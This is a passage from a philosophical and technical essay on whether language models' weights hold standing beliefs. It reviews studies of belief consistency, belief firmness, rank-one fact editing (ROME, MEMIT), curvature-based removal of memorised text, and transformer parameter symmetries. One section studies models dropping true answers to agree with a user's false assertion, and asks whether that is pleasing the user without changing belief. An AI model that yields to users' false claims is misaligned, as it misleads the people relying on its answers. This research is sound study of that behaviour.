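Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single degree of belief could explain a model's answers to differently worded questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. A model had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social-science experiment had the higher average result. They asked 16 questions about each case, three about how likely something was and thirteen about what decision to make, such as whether to screen the patient.

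Some of the prompts posed the same decision in different words. One instructed the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 33.3 per cent. Another described missing a sick patient as twice as bad as screening a healthy one. A third offered a bet that would win two points if the patient was ill and lose one otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $2p - (1-p) > 0$, or $p > 1/3$. A model that assigns the disease a probability of 0.4 should therefore choose to screen in the first two cases and take the bet in the third.

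Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to estimate one number $z$ for each case, between 0 and 1, and used $z$ to predict the others. For a yes-or-no question $j$, they assumed that

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. Each question has its own $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$, but the case affects the answer only through $z$.

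For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. They also often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently, but the strongest models mostly did not show this effect.

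Because the 16 answers came from separate prompts that shared the description of the case, their agreement is good evidence that a capable model's weights respond steadily to the same facts. But the model had no belief about the patient before the prompt described him. Any standing belief it has here is more general, such as that kidney disease is more common in old age, and the study did not test such beliefs directly. It also did not test how steady the answers would be if someone insisted on a false answer or asked the model to adopt another person's opinions.

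Smolin and Wilder also measured how much a model's answers depend on the context. They had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it had written. Answers that followed one piece helped to predict answers that followed another, but usually less well than answers from the same piece did. So the weights seem to make some opinions about a case more likely than others, but the text the model happens to write has a large effect on which one it ends up with.

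### The same answer held more or less firmly

Two believers can give the same answer and still differ in how easily they would change it. Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of a coin, and another has seen twenty in forty. An ideal observer who starts with no preference between possible rates, and has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, gives the next head a probability of

$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

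This is 0.5 for both people. If the next toss is a head, it rises to 0.60 for the first person and only 0.51 for the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured this firmness in nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. They gave a model either a full record of past tosses or a summary of the counts, added 16 new tosses, and looked at how its estimate changed. If $\pi$ is the proportion of heads in the old evidence and $\kappa$ the proportion in the $m$ new tosses, they fitted

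$$p_{\text{post}} = c + a\pi + S\kappa, \qquad w = m\,\frac{a}{S}.$$

The number $w$ measures how many new tosses the old belief is worth. They call it the belief's weight, which is unrelated to a network's weights. For an ideal observer who has learned the results of 64 tosses, $w$ is 64, whether the evidence came as a record or a summary.

Across the nine models, a record of 64 tosses was worth between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary of them was worth between 9 and 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. In six models, the researchers also compared records and summaries that had led to almost the same estimate. When the models were then given the same 16 new tosses, the two estimates moved by clearly different amounts in five of the six. The estimate based on the summary moved further in four of those models, and the one based on the record moved further in the fifth.

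The wording of the question mattered too. For Qwen3.5-397B, a summary was worth about 9 tosses when the question was how many heads to expect in the next hundred, and 25 when it was the probability of a head on the next toss.

Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no count of their evidence and instead work out each answer anew from the text. When three of the models wrote down the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, which supports this proposal. The researchers also changed some models' activations so that the models answered as if they had seen a different record. In two 8-billion-parameter models, 16 new tosses removed most of this change, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, the change lasted about as well as a belief from a real record, so the explanation may not hold for every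 design.

These results make it harder to identify a belief by the answer a model gives. If part of believing something is being disposed to revise it in certain ways, two contexts can produce the same estimate without producing the same belief. But the study tested only beliefs about a coin that were either formed from the prompt or induced by the researchers through the model's activations. When a model names the capital of France, the prompt contains no record of evidence to draw on, so the weights have to supply the answer and help determine how much contrary evidence would change it. The study did not measure this resistance to evidence for beliefs acquired in training.

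### What happens inside when a user contradicts a fact

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied such contradictions as part of a test of a proposed indicator of consciousness. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-instruct and Gemma-3-27B-instruct on facts that the model stated correctly when nothing in the prompt contradicted them. They then added false claims and examined the model's activations while it reasoned towards an answer.

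To find out what an activation vector represented, the researchers copied it into a second run of the same model, where it replaced the vector for "x" in the prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the resulting text mentioned the true answer or the false one, and repeated this for many positions and layers. Their score is the share of vectors that produced the true answer minus the share that produced the false one, so a positive score means the true answer was dominant.

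| Prompt | Median score, Gemma | Median score, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| False answer mentioned in a neutral sentence | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False answer credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| False answer simply asserted | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False answer credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False answer asserted, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

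Llama's scores fit the idea of a masked belief fairly well. A contradiction lowered the true answer's score, but that score typically stayed above the false answer's. In Gemma, the false answer usually scored higher after a contradiction.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that models may change their answers to please users without changing what they believe. In both models, when the final answer was false, the false answer also tended to dominate the activations. This is weak evidence that not every changed answer is insincere. It is weak because the method detects that a model is representing New York, not that it accepts New York as the capital, and a model explaining why a user is wrong also has to represent New York. However, the neutral sentences lowered the scores much less than the assertions did, so mentioning a city cannot fully explain the lower scores.

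Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also strengthened the answer a model had not chosen by adding a vector that represented it to the model's activations. Across both models and two kinds of question, this shifted the balance towards that answer in 66.7 to 85.4 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The activations therefore have some influence on the answer. But a shift counted as a success even if the final answer stayed the same, so the success rates don't show how often the activations decide it.

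The researchers define beliefs as representations that arise in response to an input, and they study changes only within a single context, so their results are about occurrent states. The standing state matters only to their choice of facts, which were ones the model got right when nobody contradicted the answer. Gemma's weights would produce those right answers again in the next conversation. Its scores could mean that the belief belongs to the weights and the context together, or that the weights hold a standing belief that one confident sentence can override.

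## Whether single facts can be found and edited in the weights

If a model's weights hold its beliefs as separate items, researchers should be able to find the item for one fact and change it without disturbing the rest. In the example from Ramsey and colleagues, Henry forgets only where the car keys are. Researchers have tried to produce similarly isolated changes in language models by making small edits to their weights.

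### Feed-forward layers as memories

Most of this work looks for facts in the feed-forward layers, each of which has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function $f$ between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues pointed out that such a layer works much like a lookup. Leaving out constant terms, its output for an input vector $x$ is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i,$$

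where the first matrix supplies the vectors $k_i$, or keys, and the second supplies the vectors $v_i$, or values. When $x$ matches a key closely, the layer adds a large amount of the corresponding value to its output. Unlike the keys and values used in attention, these are weights, so they are the same for every input.

Geva and colleagues conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value represents the tokens likely to follow. For example, one key might respond to phrases about France's capital, and its value might make "Paris" more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes keys and values the same way, and says that a layer typically has four times as many key-value pairs as its input vector has numbers.

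The equation is true of every feed-forward layer, even one with random weights, so it cannot show that a layer stores facts. Showing this requires experiments on trained models.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a method called causal tracing. It compares three runs of a model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

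1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, which usually spoils the answer.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean vector, at one position and layer, and let the network compute the rest.

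If putting back a single vector makes "Seattle" likely again, that vector carried information the answer depended on.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They proposed that the middle feed-forward layers retrieve facts about a subject once its name is complete, and that attention in later layers carries them to the end of the prompt.

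Causal tracing measures activations, so it shows where information about the Space Needle is while the model answers. To test whether the feed-forward weights stored the fact, Meng and colleagues had to change those weights.

### How a rank-one edit works

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix $W$ of a single feed-forward layer as a memory. Each key is the whole list of numbers $f(x \cdot k_i)$ that the layer computes from an input, rather than one of the individual vectors $k_i$ above, and $W$ turns this list into a value. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the researchers follow four steps.

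1. They choose a middle layer, guided by the average results of causal tracing.
2. They compute a key $k_*$ for the subject. They put 50 short random texts in front of "Eiffel Tower", record the layer's key at the last token of the name each time, and take the average.
3. They solve for a value $v_*$. With the weights held fixed, they search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's own output at that token. The search also penalises changes to how the model continues "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower remains a tower.
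4. They add a matrix to $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$.

The last step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The added matrix has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers multiplied by a row. The matrix $C$, which the researchers estimate from a sample of Wikipedia, summarises the keys that the layer computes for ordinary text. Including $C$ keeps the change to the layer's other memories as small as possible.

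A memory with two-number keys and values is enough to show this. Suppose the first number in a value favours "Paris" and the second favours "Rome". The memory holds two landmarks, the Eiffel Tower with key $(1, 0)$ and the Louvre with key $(1, 1)$, and gives both the value $(1, 0)$, for Paris:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

To move the tower to Rome, we set $k_* = (1, 0)$ and $v_* = (0, 1)$. The value has to change by $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$. With just these two keys,

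$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the denominator of $\Lambda$ is 1. The edited matrix is therefore

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The tower's key now gives $(0, 1)$, or Rome, and the Louvre's key still gives $(1, 0)$, or Paris. Without $C$, the row in the added matrix would have been $(1, 0)$, and the Louvre's key would also have given Rome, because it too starts with a 1.

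The edit also affects keys that the memory never held. Every key of the form $(1, t)$ gave Paris before the edit and gives $(t, 1-t)$ after it, so $(1, 0.1)$ now mostly gives Rome and $(1, 0.8)$ still mostly gives Paris. The edit affects inputs whose keys are close to the tower's, regardless of what those inputs mean.

### How well the edits worked

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false statements. They compared it with fine-tuning one layer on each false statement, with and without a limit on how much each weight could change. The table gives the percentage of cases in which GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer a higher probability than the alternative. For similar subjects, the desired answer is the original one, because an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location should not change the model's answer about the Louvre's.

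| Method | The edited statement | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Only ROME did well in all three columns. In one test, the researchers changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model then wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine, but described the physicist Robert Millikan as it had before.

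On their project page, the researchers distinguish knowing a fact from repeating words by rote, because knowledge carries over to other contexts. The Curie example suggests that ROME does more than implant a sentence, and it supports Budding's view that one internal structure can cause many related answers. But it doesn't show that ROME found where the model had stored the old fact.

### Why the traced layer is not the best one to edit

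In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, already knew. If causal tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers where the trace for that fact is strongest. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

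At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the traces raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Many facts had their strongest traces outside the layers usually edited, yet editing them in those layers still worked.

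ROME's average success rate was above 96 per cent in every layer tested except the last, so the traces had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the traces explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation in success. They were most predictive when the editing task used the same noisy input as causal tracing, but even then it was better to ignore them and pick an early-to-middle layer.

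Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer supplied the old answer. If an edit changes a model's answer from "Paris" to "Rome", the weights that produced "Paris" might all still be there, outweighed by the edited layer's new output. In that case the edit would have masked the old belief without removing it.

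These experiments used short English prompts on two models, neither larger than GPT-J. They show that, in these models, a successful edit does not confirm that causal tracing found where the fact is stored. They leave open whether another method could find it.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Chalmers describes model editing as "in effect" changing a system's beliefs. He mentions that a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also generates advice to fly to Rome to see it. But he thinks the representations involved are fragile, and cites tests that Thibodeau published in 2022 as *But is it really in Rome*.

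Thibodeau tested edits on GPT-2 and GPT-J. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model generated text about Rome when the prompt contained the words "Eiffel Tower". When the prompt asked about Rome's famous tower without naming it, the model generated text about the Colosseum, and a prompt about Paris could still produce text that placed the Eiffel Tower there. Another edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model then answered "English" if the prompt named her, but "French" if it described her by a film she had appeared in.

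An edit about what cheese is made from had no effect on "fromage", the French word for cheese, but it sometimes changed the answers for particular cheeses. One would expect this if the edit spreads to nearby keys, as in the two-number example. Similarly, a prompt that starts from Rome contains no token at which the model would compute the key for "Eiffel Tower", so the new value is never used. Meng and colleagues had themselves reported that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

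Thibodeau's tests were informal, and the results often depended on the exact prompt, but they show that an edited model can lack much of what we expect of someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. On Schwitzgebel's account, the model would probably be an in-between case, with some of the right dispositions but not others. On Davies's account, it may have tacit knowledge of a narrower rule that covers prompts naming the tower.

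People normally change a belief because they get new evidence, and then work out what else has to change. An edit to the weights gives the model no evidence and no chance to work out what follows. Thibodeau compares it to brain surgery. A person whose memory a surgeon had altered might be just as inconsistent at first as an edited model, but could notice the conflict and resolve it for good, while a model with frozen weights can resolve it only within a conversation.

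It is also unclear what some of the further changes should be. An edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome doesn't specify whether someone moved it there or it was never in Paris. A reader of Thibodeau's post commented that even perfect editing tools would leave the task underspecified. A model therefore needn't have an answer about what now stands on the tower's old site in Paris. But the failure to name the Eiffel Tower when asked about Rome is still an error, because the edited fact puts the tower there in either case.

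Despite these failures, the original belief may have been broader than the edited one. Before the edit, the model could name Paris when asked about the tower and the tower when asked about Paris, probably because its training text linked them in both directions. What we count as one belief may therefore rest on several separate associations in the weights, and the edit may have changed only one of them. If so, no single item in the weights is the model's belief about the Eiffel Tower, even though each association could be found and changed.

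### Editing many facts

ROME was a research tool for changing one fact at a time. According to Thibodeau, it could make about ten edits before a model's performance got worse. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each change over several layers. It can make up to 10,000 edits, according to *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023).

In early work, a single ROME edit to certain facts could make a model collapse. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced these collapses to irregularities in the method's code. After correcting them, they no longer saw collapse, even in long series of edits. The collapses were therefore not evidence that those facts were too entangled with everything else to change.

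The short tests in common use may also have made edits look better than they were. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues asked edited models to write longer passages. The ratings of these passages had very little relationship to scores based on the next few words.

More recent results are less favourable to editing weights. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer, gives it for paraphrases, leaves unrelated answers alone, and draws the right conclusions from the new fact. They call the last standard portability and say many studies have neglected it. They also check whether an edited model can still solve mathematical problems.

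They found that methods that edit weights consistently damaged the models' core abilities. A simple system that stored new facts as text and retrieved them when needed did better in every condition they tested. This is a good reason to leave the weights alone if the goal is an up-to-date chatbot. But such a system puts the new fact in the context, so its success is little evidence about whether the weights hold separate beliefs. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026), another study of editing, leaves out external memories for this reason.

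Ren and colleagues explain the damage by the way activations vary. Over a sample of $n$ inputs, a layer's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Let $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ be their typical size in direction $k$. If an edit changes the activations by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}.$$

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $\sigma_k$ is about 4,900 in the strongest direction and 0.00004 in the weakest. Relative to the normal signal, a change of the same size is therefore more than 100 million times larger in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Later layers may amplify such distortions, and repeated edits add to them.

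The mathematics alone doesn't establish that an edit does harm, because a direction in which activations hardly vary may contribute almost nothing to the output. Ren and colleagues say they don't assume that such directions are meaningful. The measured loss of ability is better evidence of harm, and it suggests that changing one fact tends to disturb other things the same weights do, as one might expect if those weights underlie many dispositions.

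An edited fact may be stored more separately in the weights than a learned one. ROME adds a rank-one matrix to a single layer. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this pattern to identify the edited layer, and how to infer from the edited weights which relation was changed, such as a landmark's location. Ordinary training adjusts all the weights together, so we should not expect a learned fact to leave such a distinct pattern.

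### Separating recall from reasoning

Even if single facts are hard to isolate, the weights might divide more broadly into parts used for recall and parts used for general skills. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for such a division in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* by measuring curvature, roughly how sharply the loss rises as the weights move from their trained values in a given direction.

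When a model has memorised a text word for word, the loss on that text is very sensitive to changes in the weights along a few directions, which differ from one memorised text to another. Suppose each of 1,000 texts has its own direction with curvature 100, and all of them share one direction with curvature 10. Averaged over the texts, each text's own direction has a curvature of only 0.1, while the shared direction still has 10. Directions with low average curvature should therefore include those that affect the loss on only a few texts.

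Merullo and colleagues split weight matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public, into rank-one components. They ordered the components by estimated average curvature, removed those with the lowest curvature, and compared the edited model's accuracy with the original's.

| Task | Accuracy kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source in the prompt | 93–99% |
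| Factual questions without a source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edited model was worse at recalling facts from its weights but could still use facts supplied in the prompt, much as a person who has forgotten some history can still read a history book. This is fairly good evidence that recalling a fact and using it depend partly on different components of the weights.

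Someone could then give a mixed answer. The components that let a model read and reason would be its functional architecture, and the components it needs for recall would be the basis of its standing beliefs.

The arithmetic results don't fit this division well. Addition is a standard example of a procedure, yet arithmetic suffered more than factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original until the last step, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. Merullo and colleagues say the model may have memorised many sums, or may calculate them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use, but they cannot determine which with their method. The result also complicates the finding by Ren and colleagues, because if arithmetic is unusually fragile, a lower mathematics score may overstate the damage an edit does to reasoning.

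The effect also varied between kinds of fact. Accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, while accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78 per cent relative to the original model. So the experiment seems to separate what many texts use from what few texts use, rather than facts from procedures. By that standard, a well-known fact such as France's capital might count as architecture and the ability to add as belief. A philosopher who wants a mixed answer therefore needs another way to draw the line, such as whether evidence can change what a component contributes, which curvature doesn't measure.

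Even the coarse division is blurred. Each component is a pattern spread across a whole matrix, so a single weight normally belongs to many components. Most factual recall also survived the edit, and Merullo and colleagues expect that further training could bring back some of the memorised text. For now, the experiment supports the claim that tasks differ in how much they depend on widely shared components, in two fairly small models from one family.

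## Different weights that compute the same function

The place where a fact sits in the weights is partly arbitrary. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2's weights file could reorder many of its numbers, or replace them with different ones, and get a network that gives every token the same probability after every context. A change of this kind is a parameter symmetry. If $g$ is the change, $\theta$ the weights and $f$ the function that the inference code computes, then

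$$f(g\theta, s) = f(\theta, s) \quad\text{for every context } s.$$

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries of many kinds of network. A little algebra is enough to derive the main ones in a transformer.

### Reordering units and heads

In a feed-forward layer's sum, $\sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\,v_i$, where $f$ is now the nonlinear function, each term comes from one hidden unit. The order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so two units can swap places without changing it, as long as each keeps its own key and value. In the weights file, this requires the same swap in both of the layer's matrices. In *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) also include the bias, a constant that the layer adds to each unit's match with its key. The bias has to move with its unit.

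Some networks allow other changes besides reordering. If the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, doubling a unit's key and bias and halving its value leaves the output unchanged. GPT-2 uses a smooth curve called GELU, and doubling the input to GELU doesn't exactly double its output. A layer with GELU allows only reordering, as Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*.

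Reordering the attention heads within a layer also leaves the function unchanged, if each head keeps its own four matrices. Three of these, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, are for the head's queries, keys and values, and the fourth, $W_O$, turns its result into a vector of the network's usual length. The order makes no difference because the layer adds up the results from all its heads.

### Matrices that cancel out

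Within a head, the network multiplies a vector by $W_V$, takes a weighted sum over positions, and multiplies the result by $W_O$. Nothing nonlinear happens to the values in between, so only the product $W_V W_O$ matters. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_V M)(M^{-1} W_O) = W_V W_O.$$

One can therefore replace $W_V$ with $W_V M$ and $W_O$ with $M^{-1}W_O$. In the simplest case, $M$ doubles the values and $M^{-1}$ halves them again. In general, $M$ can mix all 64 numbers in one of GPT-2's value vectors, and $M^{-1}$ then unmixes them.

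Queries and keys affect the output only through their dot products. For vectors $x$ and $y$, written as rows, the score is $xW_Q W_K^\top y^\top$. Replacing $W_Q$ with $W_Q M$ and $W_K$ with $W_K (M^{-1})^\top$ leaves it unchanged, because

$$W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top.$$

Many newer models use rotary position encoding, which restricts this symmetry. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different pairs turn at different speeds. If $R_d$ is the combined rotation for two tokens that are $d$ positions apart, the score becomes $xW_Q R_d W_K^\top y^\top$. Inserting $M$ and its inverse now gives

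$$xW_Q\, M R_d M^{-1}\, W_K^\top y^\top,$$

which equals the original score for every distance only if $M R_d = R_d M$. A matrix that rotates or rescales each pair separately satisfies this condition. One that mixes different pairs doesn't, because the pairs turn at different speeds, and neither does one that stretches a pair in only one direction. For a head with queries of length 64, $M$ has 4,096 freely adjustable numbers without rotary encoding and only 64 with it, an angle and a scale for each of the 32 pairs. The value and output matrices keep all their freedom, since the encoding rotates only queries and keys.

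### How many versions of GPT-2 there are

GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, so the restriction doesn't apply to it. The small GPT-2 has 12 layers, each with 3,072 hidden units and 12 heads. The number of ways to reorder its units and heads is

$$(3072!)^{12} \times (12!)^{12} \approx 10^{112{,}680}.$$

The model's units and heads can be reordered in far more ways than there are full-length contexts in its machine table ($10^{4814}$), though these reorderings are still a tiny fraction of all possible settings of its weights. Each reordering gives a different list of numbers if no two units in a layer, and no two heads, are exact copies.

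The count leaves out some permutations. *Interfaces and Modules* (Kozyra and Bronstein, 2026) also includes permutations of the numbers within each head's queries and keys, within its values, and within the 768-number vectors that pass from layer to layer, which brings the total to about $10^{140{,}226}$. The invertible matrices add infinitely many more settings. GPT-2's 144 heads have two such matrices each, with 4,096 numbers per matrix, so about 1.2 million numbers can vary continuously without changing what the network computes in exact arithmetic. On a real computer, rounding may produce tiny differences.

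There may also be symmetries that nobody has listed. In *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) prove that a single attention layer without rotary encoding has no symmetries beyond the head permutations and invertible matrices described above. Their proof assumes that the heads' query-key products are all different and that these and the value-output products have the highest rank their dimensions allow. But the theorem covers one layer's attention, not a whole transformer, and it leaves out biases. Kozyra and Bronstein mention a further symmetry that involves biases. Adding the same vector to every key in a head changes all of a query's scores by the same amount, so the attention shares stay the same.

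### One table, many sets of weights

On description A, all these versions of GPT-2 have the same machine table. This is another reason, besides the table's size, why the weights cannot be identical with it, since two different lists of numbers cannot both be identical with the same thing. The weights realise the table, as gears or transistors can realise the parity detector.

On description B, the weights are part of the machine's state, so GPT-2 with its hidden units reordered is in a different state from the original, though no sequence of inputs could reveal the difference. Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, studies such duplicates in Turing machines. He calls two internal states behaviourally equivalent if a machine starting in either would always do the same things to its tape and move its head in the same way. He proves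 that, for every Turing machine, there is one that behaves identically and has no two equivalent states. To build it, he takes two equivalent states, redirects every transition that leads to one so that it leads to the other, deletes the unused state, and repeats until no duplicates are left. A similar procedure applied to description B would merge all the reordered versions of GPT-2.

Malicki concludes that mental states reduce to behavioural ones if we rely on machine functionalism alone. Someone could insist that the machine with duplicates is the better model of a mind, but they would need a reason other than the machine's behaviour. Likewise, anyone who thinks two versions of GPT-2 with the same table have different beliefs needs a reason from outside the table.

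A surface dispositionalist, who counts only dispositions to produce outputs, must attribute the same beliefs to all these versions. If the original GPT-2 believes that Paris is the capital of France, so does every reordered copy. This seems right, because it would be strange if sorting the rows of a file changed what a model thinks. If the copies share beliefs, a belief also can't be identified with the numbers at a fixed place in the weights. An edit calculated for the original GPT-2 wouldn't work on a reordered copy unless it was reordered too.

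### Whether the new internals represent the same things

Reordering hidden units gives a representationalist little reason to think that a network's representations have changed. Suppose unit 40 responds to phrases about France's capital and makes "Paris" more likely. After a reordering, unit 2,900 responds to the same phrases and has the same effect. It carries the same information, and the network uses it in the same way. So the network still has the representation on both of the ideas about content that Chalmers describes, information and use.

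Mixing a head's values with an invertible matrix $M$ changes more. If the fifth number in a value vector used to be high for the names of capitals, that signal may now be spread over all 64 numbers. A probe trained on the original vectors would give wrong results on the new ones. It doesn't need retraining, though, because applying $M^{-1}$ to the new vectors recovers the old ones exactly. In *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, François and Ravera (2026) regard the coordinates of queries, keys and values as arbitrary and propose describing attention with quantities that such changes don't affect, such as the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$.

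This suggests that a theory of content should not let what a model represents depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A claim that one particular number in a value vector represents capitals depends on coordinates that could have been different without affecting anything the model does. A claim about a hidden unit in GPT-2's feed-forward layers is easier to defend, because the known symmetries can move the unit but cannot mix it with others. A representationalist who accepts this constraint can treat all the symmetric versions of GPT-2 as having the same representations in different coordinates.

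These symmetries also preserve tacit knowledge as Davies and Budding understand it. If one mechanism causes all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, it still causes them after a reordering or a change of coordinates.

But two networks can compute the same function without being related in any of these ways. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU unit that computes $\max(0, ax+b)$. With $a = 0$, it outputs 0 for every input whether $b$ is 0 or −1, and no reordering or rescaling turns one setting into the other. The two settings also respond differently to small changes. Raising $b$ by 0.1 changes the output to 0.1 if $b$ was 0, but leaves it at 0 if $b$ was −1.

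Networks of different sizes can compute the same function. Theus and colleagues point out that one can split an attention head into two heads that use the same attention shares and divide its output between them. Disabling one of the two would remove only part of the original head's effect. In principle, networks that compute the same function could differ much more internally. Budding's memorising network and her network with a common factor would be an example if each gave the right answer to every possible prompt. The surface dispositionalist has to treat these pairs like the reordered copies, whereas a representationalist has a reason to treat at least some of them differently.

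Showing that two networks compute the same function is hard in practice. Zhao and colleagues describe changes to the weights that preserve the outputs for one batch of inputs but not for others. Two models that agree on every prompt in a test may therefore be different machines.

### Equal answers but different lessons

Networks that compute the same function can also differ in what they would learn. Consider a model with two weights, $f(x) = abx$, that we want to output 2 when $x = 1$. The output depends on the weights only through $ab$, so (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) give the same function. This is the smallest case of the value-output symmetry, with $a$ as the value matrix, $b$ as the output matrix and $M = 2$.

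Let the loss be half the squared error, $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. Its gradient is $(ab-2)b$ for $a$ and $(ab-2)a$ for $b$, so each weight's gradient depends on the size of the other weight. With a step size of 0.1, one step of training has these effects:

| Starting weights | Output before | Gradient | New weights | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (1.1, 1.1) | 1.21 |
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (−0.5, −2) | (2.05, 0.7) | 1.435 |
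| (10, 0.1) | 1 | (−0.1, −10) | (10.01, 1.1) | 11.011 |

All three models gave the same output for every $x$ before training. After the same lesson, the model that started at (2, 0.5) has moved about twice as far as the one that started at (1, 1), and the model that started at (10, 0.1) has overshot the target badly. With $e = 2 - ab$ for the error and $\eta$ for the step size, the new output is

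$$ab + \eta e(a^2+b^2) + \eta^2e^2ab.$$

The present function fixes $ab$ but leaves $a^2+b^2$ open, and for a small step this sum determines how far the output moves.

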